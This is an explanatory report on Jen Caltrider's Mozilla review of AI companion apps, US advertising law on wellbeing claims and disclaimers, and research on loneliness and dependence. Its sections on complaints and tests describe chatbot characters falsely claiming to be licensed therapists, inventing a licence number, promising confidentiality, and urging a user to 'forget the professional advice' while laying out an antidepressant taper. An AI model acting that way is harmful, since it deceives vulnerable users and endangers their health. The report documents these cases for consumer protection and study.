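# Jen Caltrider on AI companion apps: wellbeing marketing and legal disclaimers

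## Who is Jen Caltrider, and what did her team find in companion apps' marketing and terms?

Jen Caltrider is a privacy researcher who created and led *Privacy Not Included (the asterisk is part of the name), a buyer's guide to the privacy and security of apps and internet-connected products. The guide belonged to the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In February 2024, Caltrider and two colleagues, Misha Rykov and Zoë MacDonald, published a review of eleven chatbots that act as a girlfriend, boyfriend or close friend, and gave all eleven a warning label. Most of their objections concerned personal data. They also found that the companies behind several apps advertised better mood or mental health but did not stand by that promise in the contracts users accept. Caltrider called this deceptive.

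Caltrider came to the work from journalism. In her biography under the Mozilla Foundation article on the review, she writes that a "rather unplanned stint" on a master's degree in artificial intelligence taught her she was better at telling stories than at writing code, which led to a career covering technology at CNN. In *Rapid Fire*, a Mozilla interview from about 2021, she explained how the guide began. In 2017 she and her colleagues wanted to publish a shopping guide but doubted they had the resources to review products. Caltrider thought a buyer's guide without reviews made no sense, so she teamed up with Janice Tsai, who had been researching connected products at Mozilla. By the fourth edition the guide covered nearly 200 products, and Caltrider was still reading the fine print with one researcher.

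She openly wanted to change what companies do. When the team reported that a video call platform accepted weak passwords, the company tightened its login rules within a day or two. The guide is advocacy, written for shoppers in a joking tone, which helps explain some of its stronger phrases. The team also had relevant experience before it reviewed chatbots. The press list on MozillaWiki's *Foundation/Privacy not included*, an archive copy of the guide's explanatory pages, includes coverage of the team's work on dating apps, period trackers, cars and, in 2022 and 2023, mental health apps, whose language the companion apps were borrowing.

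The guide seems to have closed. In *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, a user reported that Mozilla retired the site on 11 August 2026 and pointed readers to the Wayback Machine for the old reviews. Another user said the site "had been stagnant for a long time". Mozilla had already moved its product reviews to a magazine called *Nothing Personal*. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) announced the magazine in October 2025 with Bourree Lam as executive editor and did not mention Caltrider.

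Her current job is less clear. WPR, a public radio broadcaster, lists her as the guide's founder and program director, and on the undated author page Mozilla Foundation's *Jen Caltrider* she writes that she still leads it, which is very unlikely to be current. The last description with a firm date is from 7 October 2024, when she appeared as program director on a podcast of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. That episode, CDT's *Talking Tech with Jen Caltrider & Michal Luria on AI Companions* (2024), returned to the subject of the February review. In its summary, CDT writes that many developers of romantic companions lack mature privacy and security protocols, which leaves users' health details unprotected. It does not mention wellbeing advertising, so her charge of deception rests on what she said when the review came out.

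### What the team reviewed, and how

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot as a conversational AI product centred on a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas an ordinary assistant is centred on a task. A romantic chatbot is a companion chatbot that simulates a love affair or a sexual relationship. Both use a large language model to generate replies. This is a kind of AI that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it.

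A companion app usually comes with two documents that people easily mix up. The terms (also "terms of service" or "terms and conditions") are the contract between the user and the company, including whatever the company refuses to be responsible for. In the privacy policy, the company states what personal data it collects, uses and shares. If a company wants to make clear that it is not a therapist, it normally does so in a clause of the terms called a disclaimer. Its wellbeing claims, that the app helps with mood, loneliness or mental health, are on the website or the app store page, where people decide whether to download the app.

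According to Mozilla Foundation's *About our Methodology*, the guide's reviewers read privacy policies, company websites, app store listings, news reports and research papers. They did not buy products and test them in a laboratory, because consumers can't do that either. They also wrote to each company at least three times, starting at least 30 days before publication, to ask how its product met five Minimum Security Standards: encryption, automatic security updates, strong passwords, a system for managing vulnerabilities, and a public privacy policy. If a company did not answer and the reviewers could not find the answer themselves, they recorded a failure, so a "fail" can mean either that a product's security was bad or that the reviewers could not get information about it.

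The team also ran a few tests on the chatbots. They checked which passwords the apps accepted at sign-up and found that "1" could be enough. They counted trackers, the bits of code that send data about a user or device to third parties, during the first minute of use. On three apps, they measured how quickly a visitor encountered disturbing, pornographic or illicit content, and the average was five clicks and 15 seconds.

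The reviewers used "ding" to mean a mark against a product on one criterion. Four criteria counted toward the warning label: how the company uses data, how far users can control that data, the company's record of protecting it, and the security standards. A product with two of these dings normally got the label. The MozillaWiki copy also includes a stricter rule, under which failing to confirm the security standards was enough on its own, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two rules. A fifth ding, for untrustworthy AI, did not count toward the label, because companies published too little about their AI for the reviewers to compare products with any confidence.

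In the Mozilla Foundation article, the team lists "empty promises" about mental health among its reasons for giving all eleven apps the AI ding. But if the reviewers followed their published method, they based the warning labels on data handling and security, not on the mismatch between marketing and terms. That all eleven apps got the warning label is rather damning, but it doesn't show how many of them misdescribe themselves.

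The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the results on Valentine's Day, in its first guide devoted entirely to AI products. The eleven apps were Replika, Chai, EVA AI, Romantic AI, Talkie Soulful AI, CrushOn.AI, Genesia AI, iGirl, Mimico and two from the Anima brand. Together they had an estimated 100 million downloads on the Google Play Store over the previous year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can try several apps and quickly drop them, but even a small fraction of that figure would be a lot of people. Ten of the apps failed the security standards. No company answered Mozilla's questions, so the review doesn't include any company's defence of its marketing. Caltrider told TechNewsWorld, in *Mozilla Recommends ‘Swiping Left’ on AI Romance Apps*, that most of the apps came from small developers about whom it was hard to find much information.

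### The marketing beside the terms

The team quotes wellbeing claims from three apps. Talkie calls its service a "self-help program". EVA AI's makers say they offer software and content designed to "improve your mood and wellbeing". Romantic AI's maker says the app is "here to maintain your MENTAL HEALTH" (capitals in the original).

Romantic AI's claim is by far the boldest of these because it is about mental health. That is the field of psychiatrists and therapists, and the phrase carries some of their authority. Promises of self-help or a better mood are weaker, since they could also be used to sell a book or a scented candle.

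Mozilla Foundation's full review, *Romantic AI* (2024), describes an app that let users build a dream girlfriend or talk to existing characters for around $7 a week, in a "general" or a "romantic" mode. The website asked visitors whether they had ever dreamed of the best girlfriend ever. It also asked, "Wanna be a brutal boyfriend?", and promised that she would then be "a playful hottie". The reviewers wrote that the pairing of this pitch with the line about mental health left them feeling "icky". A partner who responds to brutality with playfulness is a strange thing to offer for anyone's mental health, though the reviewers neither had nor claimed to have evidence about how such role-play affects people.

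In its terms, however, the company says it provides no healthcare, medical care or mental health service. It adds, "Only your doctor, therapist, or any other specialist can do that." It also states, in capitals, that it makes no claims, representations, warranties or guarantees that the service provides therapeutic, medical or other professional help.

The company promotes its app on its website as a way to "maintain your MENTAL HEALTH", but tells users in its terms that it makes no claims of therapeutic help. These statements are consistent only if visitors understood the marketing in a loose sense, as when people say that exercise and friendship help maintain mental health without calling them therapy. The company could say that it meant this and that the terms rule out only the clinical sense. That seems to be its best defence, and it fits well enough with the company's denial that it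 is a healthcare provider. Whether visitors would understand the marketing that way, and whether it matters legally, are separate questions.

The same terms require users to acknowledge that they are talking to software "whose activity we cannot constantly control", which may be more revealing than the disclaimer. This is honest, and probably true of any company that runs a large language model, but here the company is offering to look after users' mental health without fully controlling what its product will say to them. The terms also make users responsible for rereading them periodically for changes, and the company disclaims liability for a user's "neglect of your legal rights". The app required no sign-up, which probably made users even less likely to read the disclaimer before starting to chat.

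The reviewers liked some of Romantic AI's practices and did not single it out as the worst app in the set. They approved of the company's statement that it would not sell or rent personal information, its offer to delete data for all users wherever they live, and its disclosure that it trains its models on users' chats, which they said too many chatbot companies leave out. In their worst-case scenario, a company could attract people with a girlfriend who always listens and never judges, then change the AI so that it manipulates them. They had no sign that Romantic AI had done this, but argued that an outsider could not tell.

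For Talkie, the "self-help program", the team quotes a different sort of clause. It says the company will not be liable for indirect, incidental or special damages arising from use of the service, whether the claim is in contract, negligence or anything else. The article presents this as an example of companies that "take no responsibility" for what a chatbot says or for what happens to the user afterwards. This overstates what the clause shows, because exclusions of indirect damages are standard in software contracts and this one doesn't mention mental health. The clause does show that Talkie's operator had not taken on any special duty to match the self-help label, but not that the operator denied the app was self-help. For EVA AI, the article includes the marketing line but no clause from the terms.

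Some companies were more upfront. The team found warnings on the websites for Replika, iGirl and both Anima apps that the chatbots might be offensive, unsafe or hostile. Customers might at least see these warnings, although they cover only the chatbots' behaviour and not whether the apps help anyone.

### Whose words are whose

Caltrider told TechNewsWorld that it is "deceptive and confusing" for these companies to market their products as mental health, self-help or wellbeing apps and then "clearly state in their legal documents" that they offer no mental health services. She grants that the denial is clear, but objects to companies attracting users with a claim and then denying it to protect themselves.

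Caltrider's statement is often quoted alongside a harsher one by Misha Rykov, who said that AI girlfriends "specialize in delivering dependency, loneliness, and toxicity" while prying as much data as possible out of their users. Both the article and the press release attribute that statement to him. Anyone can check Caltrider's claim by reading the two sets of documents it describes, but reading the terms can't establish Rykov's claim about what the apps do to people.

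The remark that no app was "willing to stand by that claim" in the fine print comes from the article that carries all three researchers' biographies, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. In the press release, Caltrider instead calls the market a "Wild West", complains that users have almost no control over the AI, and asks what would stop bad actors from building chatbots that befriend people to manipulate them. She made the same point about manipulation to TechNewsWorld, using the phrase "manipulation on steroids". Judging by how often she raised it, manipulation seems to have worried her more than the wellbeing slogans did.

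Caltrider's sentence is also broader than the evidence published with it. She refers to the apps in general as "them", but the team documented wellbeing claims for only three of the eleven apps and quoted an outright denial of mental health services from one, Romantic AI. TechNewsWorld's reporter also mentioned only one app when summarising the report. The team may well have seen similar disclaimers elsewhere, and its remark about the fine print implies that it had looked through the other apps' terms. But the team reported only that it found no app that stands by its claims. This is weaker than Caltrider's statement that each company retracts them, because a company's terms might not mention mental health at all.

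The Mozilla Foundation's press release contains a smaller error. It accuses the companies of posing as mental health and wellbeing platforms "while their privacy policies stated otherwise", but the example it gives is an accurate quotation from Romantic AI's Terms & Conditions, not its privacy policy. Caltrider's phrase, "legal documents", covers both privacy policies and terms.

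## Is it deceptive to advertise wellbeing and then disclaim therapy?

Caltrider's charge is that a company advertises its app as good for people's mental health, someone who is lonely or depressed downloads it expecting that sort of help, and the company denies in its terms that it offers any. Few people read the terms, so most users never learn of the denial. On this account, if the chatbot makes a user who trusted the advertisement feel worse, the company can point to the clause and leave the user to deal with the harm.

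The argument depends mostly on the third step, because if users did read the terms first, the denial would correct the advertisement and they could decide for themselves. The fourth step isn't deceptive on its own, since such clauses are routine, but it becomes objectionable when the company has also encouraged people to rely on its product for something as serious as their mental health.

A defender of the apps would reply that supporting wellbeing is not the same as providing therapy. A choir can advertise that singing lifts people's spirits and also warn that it doesn't treat depression. Both statements can be true, and the warning helps a seriously ill singer know to look for help elsewhere. Also, if regulators treated a disclaimer as proof of deception, companies might delete the disclaimer and keep the advertisement, which would leave users worse off.

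This is a good reply, but how much it excuses depends on the wording. It covers EVA AI's promise to "improve your mood and wellbeing" and probably Talkie's "self-help program", because neither sounds like an offer of treatment. It does not cover Romantic AI's "maintain your MENTAL HEALTH", because the company's terms rule out any mental health service, not just therapy. The company could still defend the slogan by reading it loosely, but under US law a harmless reading is not enough to keep an ad from being deceptive.

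### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US agency that polices deceptive advertising. The FTC (1983) set out its test in the *Policy Statement on Deception*, which its staff still treat as part of the foundation of advertising law. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably or, if the company targets a particular group, a reasonable member of that group. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement deceived anyone.

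Materiality would be easy to establish, because the FTC presumes that express claims and health claims are material. The companies' choice of audience also counts against them. The FTC's example of a susceptible group is terminally ill people reading exaggerated claims of a cure. The situation of people who want a simulated partner because they are lonely is much less serious, but a promise about mental health may well appeal most to those who are struggling.

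When a statement has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. To show that its slogan isn't misleading, Romantic AI's maker would therefore have to argue that no reasonable visitor would take it as an offer of help with a mental health problem. This is much harder than showing that some visitors would take it loosely.

The test has limits. The FTC won't pursue a company over outlandish misunderstandings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, or over obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Romantic AI's talk of the best girlfriend ever is surely such exaggeration. The agency also hesitates to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate. At about $7 a week, the app was fairly cheap, but a user can't easily tell whether it is maintaining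 their mental health.

The FTC warned in 1983 that accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. It added that a seller who uses deception to make first contact with a buyer may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. Both points apply to a company that advertises wellbeing in an app store and disclaims therapy in its terms.

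The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022, which covers health apps as well as dietary supplements, is more specific. It says online disclosures should be unavoidable, and it treats anything behind a hyperlink as avoidable. A disclosure is also inadequate if a significant minority of consumers still take away the misleading claim. A disclosure may clarify an ambiguous claim, but "it can't directly contradict a claim".

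The staff's example is a smartphone app whose developer claims its flashing lights treat acne. Just below the claim, in the same size and style of print, the developer states that the app is for entertainment only and not for treating any medical condition. The staff consider this disclaimer ineffective, although it is much more prominent than Romantic AI's.

The two cases differ because the acne developer promised to treat a named condition and Romantic AI's maker didn't. But other examples in the guidance make this difference less important. The staff think consumers will probably take a claim that a supplement helps "maintain a healthy nose and throat" in winter to mean that it prevents colds. They read "maintains joint health and mobility", next to before-and-after pictures, as a claim about arthritis. By the same reasoning, saying that an app maintains mental health could imply that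 it protects against mental illness. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a court might disagree.

Another rule in the guidance makes the disclaimer less important than Caltrider's argument suggests. A company must have adequate support for an objective claim before publishing it, and for health benefits this generally means competent and reliable scientific evidence. Softening the claim with "helps" or "may" doesn't remove this requirement. So EVA AI's slogan, which doesn't contradict a denial of therapy, could still be unlawful if its makers had no evidence that the app improves wellbeing. They might answer that "mood" is too subjective for this rule, and the FTC does generally leave subjective claims about taste or feel alone, but that defense would be harder to make for "wellbeing".

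### Wellness products and medical devices

Companies also have a regulatory reason to deny that they offer therapy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, however, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, revised in January 2026, the FDA also largely leaves alone low-risk products that make only general wellness claims. An app that claims to help with relaxation or stress is making a wellness claim, but one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder is making a medical claim.

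A company that wants its app to count as a wellness product therefore has good reason to say that the app treats nothing. This suggests that the disclaimer is written for regulators and courts at least as much as for users. The FDA might count even Romantic AI's slogan as a wellness claim, since it names no illness.

The FTC doesn't follow this division. Its staff explain in the health guidance that advertising law makes no sharp distinction between categories of health product or claim, and that they follow the same steps for all of them. A wellness app that needs no FDA clearance can therefore still be advertised deceptively. A company may satisfy the FDA by saying its app is not a medical device, but that doesn't settle Caltrider's complaint.

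### The complaint against Replika

On 28 January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Their main argument about the marketing was that Luka lacked support for its claims, which differs from Caltrider's argument.

*TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the filers' own summary, published by Tech Justice Law Project, says that Luka promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation. The filers cite advertisements that offer to resolve loneliness and relationship difficulties, and others that present Replika as a language teacher or financial coach. They also allege that Luka misstated scientific research and invented testimonials, attaching real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine.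 They say several of the advertisements addressed teenagers. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that Luka also boasted in its advertisements that users forget they are talking to an AI.

The allegation about testimonials is the easiest to judge, because a fake review is deceptive whether the product offers wellbeing or therapy. The allegation about clinical validation is harder, because an app can have some favourable research behind it without a clinical trial. The FTC would have to compare that research with what each advertisement promised. Adam Billen of Encode went further and said Replika promises a "professional girlfriend and therapist" that will treat users' mental illness. This is his description of the marketing, not a quotation from an advertisement. If Luka did explicitly promise this, the defence that it only offers wellbeing would fail.

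Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Chow was unsure how the FTC would react under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had argued in 2024 against regulating targeted advertising for its emotional effects. The agency does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

### Chatbots that claim to be licensed therapists

In June 2025 a larger coalition, made up of the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups, filed a complaint about Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to chat with, and Meta AI Studio, a similar tool from the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia.

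Here the false claims came from the chatbots themselves. Character.AI's most popular therapist character had the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and more than 46 million interactions. It told the testers that it was a licensed counsellor and that anything they shared was confidential. A character on Meta's platform claimed licences in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 more jurisdictions. The testers also created their own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number, which the testers could not find in the state board's register.

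That last test matters because the companies might blame the users who create the characters, but here the creator had told the truth and the model generated the false claim. The testers also report that ChatGPT did not claim a licence or confidentiality when they tried it, which suggests that companies can prevent such claims.

Both companies have rules against this use. Meta's terms forbid users to "solicit professional advice", including medical advice, so a person who asks a therapist character for help may be breaking the contract. Character.AI instead prohibits content that "seeks to provide" medical advice, which applies more naturally to the characters and their creators. The coalition argues that it is deceptive to ban a service in the terms while promoting it on the platform. Caltrider makes a similar argument, but the coalition's evidence is stronger because a false claim to hold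 a licence can't be defended as loosely true.

Character.AI showed a warning beside the chat that the therapist was "not a real person or licensed professional". By the FTC staff's reasoning, such a warning can't cure the character's claim to be licensed because it directly contradicts that claim. The warning also disappeared after the first few messages, as did Meta's more general notice that the messages were AI-generated.

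In *No license required*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) later tested four therapist characters and one psychiatrist on Character.AI. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant, and had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. All five characters claimed the conversation was confidential, and one falsely claimed to hold a licence.

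Two of the characters eventually gave the user a plan for tapering off the medication. One had at first asked about side effects and recommended a doctor's guidance. Later it set out a schedule of smaller doses, and when the user said their psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." OpenAI has acknowledged that its own models' safeguards can also become less reliable as conversations get longer. A warning shown only at the start is therefore missing later in the conversation, when users are most likely to need it.

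With one tester and five conversations, Hengesbach and Winters can't show how often this happens, and they don't claim to. Their test also isn't fully independent of the coalition's earlier complaint, which Winters signed. But it does show that characters of this kind were still claiming confidentiality months after that complaint.

### Five popular apps in late 2025

Character.AI presents itself as entertainment and role-play, so it is not the best guide to how ordinary companion apps advertise. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied five apps that sell companionship: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose the most widely used apps that met their criteria from a list of more than 130. Only Replika had also been in Mozilla's review.

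The researchers used a walk-through method, in which one researcher follows a script through an app while recording the screen. The first round covered sign-up, the second use before paying, and the third use after buying a subscription. For the second and third rounds, two researchers independently annotated each app, looking mainly for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

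The apps still made wellbeing claims. In its app store listing, Replika's maker said the app could improve "mental well-being", Nomi's makers promised deeper relationships, and Paradot's offered "support, companionship, solace". Solace is safe to promise, since people can also get it from a novel or a pet. Replika's claim is closer to Romantic AI's, and its sign-up included a long survey that asked about users' mental health. Since the FTC judges the overall impression, such questions could strengthen a user's belief that the app is meant to help with mental health problems.

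Rauh and colleagues counted 87 dark patterns in how the apps present information. They classed 7 as false (5 in Replika and 2 in Nomi), 18 as misleading, and the rest as unclear, missing or delayed information. The examples they give mostly concern prices and what the chatbots can do, such as a claim of "infinite" memory, so the 25 false or misleading patterns shouldn't be read as a count of health claims.

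They also found that the terms of all five apps contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the chatbot says and their own safety. Four of the companies reserved the right to change the terms immediately and without notice. The study did not test specifically for therapy disclaimers, so it can't show whether these companies deny in their terms what they advertise. It does support the first and last steps of Caltrider's argument, because the companies were still advertising emotional benefits and leaving the risk with users.

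### State laws and enforcement

Several US states have passed relevant laws, but only some cover advertising. The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bans anyone from offering or advertising therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. A promise to improve mental wellbeing could arguably fall under this definition, although the act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care. California's AB 489 covers both the advertising and the behaviour of AI systems, but only where they imply that a licensed person is providing the care. It would apply to the "licensed CBT therapist"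 but probably not to Romantic AI.

The laws written for companion chatbots do less about marketing. California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a similar procedure, along with an AI notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A company could follow both laws and still advertise that its app maintains mental health. SB 243 does let users sue without waiting for a regulator, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The EU's AI Act also requires a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, but Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single notice is enough for products designed for long and intimate use.

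No regulator seems to have ruled yet on whether a company may advertise mental health benefits and disclaim them in its terms. Texas has come closest to taking up the question. Ticong (2025) reports in *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'* that Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 and issued formal demands for information. According to Texas Scorecard, Paxton contrasted the chatbots' promises of confidentiality with terms under which the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising. Like Caltrider, he compared the companies' promises with their terms, in this case on privacy. Texas does not appear to have announced a result.

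Attorneys general in other states are also relying on existing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising rules instead of waiting for new AI statutes, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to file similar suits. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the Florida case may do little to settle what companion apps can promise.

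In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Luka was not among the seven. In March 2026, Ferguson told staff to form a Healthcare Task Force. Debevoise's *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (2026) explains that, around the same time, a federal appeals court decision in *Intuit v. FTC* made it less certain that the agency can bring deceptive advertising cases through its own administrative process. It may have to take more of them to federal court.

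The FTC then confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS News and ABC News, mentions possible unfair or deceptive acts. The agency has not published a full list of the companies or said what conduct it is examining, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers wellbeing claims.

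## Do companion apps ease loneliness or create dependence?

Caltrider's team read legal documents and tried out apps but did not measure anyone's loneliness or mental health. Their review therefore can't show whether the apps help people or, as Rykov said, deliver dependency and loneliness. Researchers have since tested both ideas, though rarely on the products Mozilla reviewed. In most of the experiments, people talked to chatbots that the researchers had built or modified. Most of the evidence on commercial apps comes from surveys, which can't easily separate an app's effects from differences in who chooses to use it.

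### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence in the apps' favour comes from experiments that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They took up the question after Replika's chief executive and her investors told them in interviews that lonely people used the app and felt less lonely as a result.

In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by about 7 points both in the AI group (from 33.5 to 26.8) and in the group that talked to a person. The fall of 3 points after YouTube was not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became about 5 points lonelier. Each group had only 37 to 58 people because the researchers had excluded half the participants,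 mostly over a confusing question, but the results held when they included those people. The human partners were other paid participants, so the experiment does not show how chatting with an AI compares with talking to a friend.

A second experiment lasted a week and began with 1,072 people. One group chatted with the AI for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Over the seven days, loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. After chatting, the AI group was less lonely than the control group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. But the control group also became less lonely during the week. In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the effect as acute rather than durable because the benefit did not build up from one session to the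 next.

The researchers also tested why the chats helped. They gave the same language model three sets of instructions, making it a caring companion, a formal assistant or a limited tool for grammar and arithmetic. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the tool. The companion's advantage came mostly from making people feel heard and less from how well it handled the conversation. Replika's maker seems to have understood this, since it advertised the app as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you".

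Because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, these experiments show that the chats caused the relief. But the participants used Jessie, a subscription-free chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's models, so the experiments do not show that any particular app has the same effect.

### Whether the relief lasts

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues' *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports the longest trial with a favourable result. It tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Half got the app for six weeks and half stayed on a waiting list. The students with the app ended up with more positive emotion, a stronger sense of belonging and somewhat greater resilience. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among those with the app.

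The effects were small, and most only narrowly reached statistical significance. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so the other group's expectations may explain some of the difference. These problems don't make the result wrong, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of an AI girlfriend, because Flourish is a wellness coach that recommends journaling, mindfulness and contact with other people. Students used it for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week.

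A trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), describes how 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing a short daily journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.

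Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting and any lack of memory could have favoured the human partners. The exchanges were also short, averaging about eight to ten messages according to Gizmodo, and Sam was a custom chatbot. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, warns that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit where students did not.

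The trial conflicts less with De Freitas's experiments than it first appears to, because De Freitas and his colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a chat, whereas Li compared it before the study and on day 15. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction. De Freitas's review also describes a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is evidence against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

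### Evidence of dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for support in a way that is hard to give up or that harms other parts of someone's life. Neither heavy use nor fondness for the chatbot is enough to establish it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some participants discussed personal topics with it to imitate the use of a companion app. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

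People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This is the finding most relevant to the team's warning, but it is only an association. Participants chose how long to chat, and those who were already feeling lonelier might well have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

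Somewhat surprisingly, people randomly assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent chatting, which the conditions themselves affected, so even this result doesn't cleanly isolate cause and effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating what makes people attached. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Kirk and colleagues trained one for relationship-seeking, which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the general model Llama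 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers measured "separation distress" by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended. People who used relationship-seeking versions averaged 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used relationship-avoiding ones, and they also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, the relationship-seeking versions lost much of their appeal, as their lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

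Across the whole trial, 23% of participants showed this pattern of wanting more of something they enjoyed less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would develop it. The pattern is an early sign of dependence, not a diagnosis of addiction, and sadness at the end of a chat is fairly mild distress. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, not the warmest, so a company can't keep increasing attachment just by making its model more affectionate.

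The warmer models improved people's mood in the moment, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the researchers found no effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who debated British policy. The trial shows that relationship-seeking behaviour can cause attachment without improving wellbeing, at least in a general model over four weeks. Companion apps are built around that behaviour, so some of this probably applies to them.

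### Users of a companion platform

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. People who sought companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, although heavier use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

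In a news summary, Stanford (2026) reports that participants who were more willing to share sensitive information tended to have lower wellbeing. In the paper, this holds only for people who named companionship as their main use. Among the others, greater willingness to share went with slightly higher wellbeing. The pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship.

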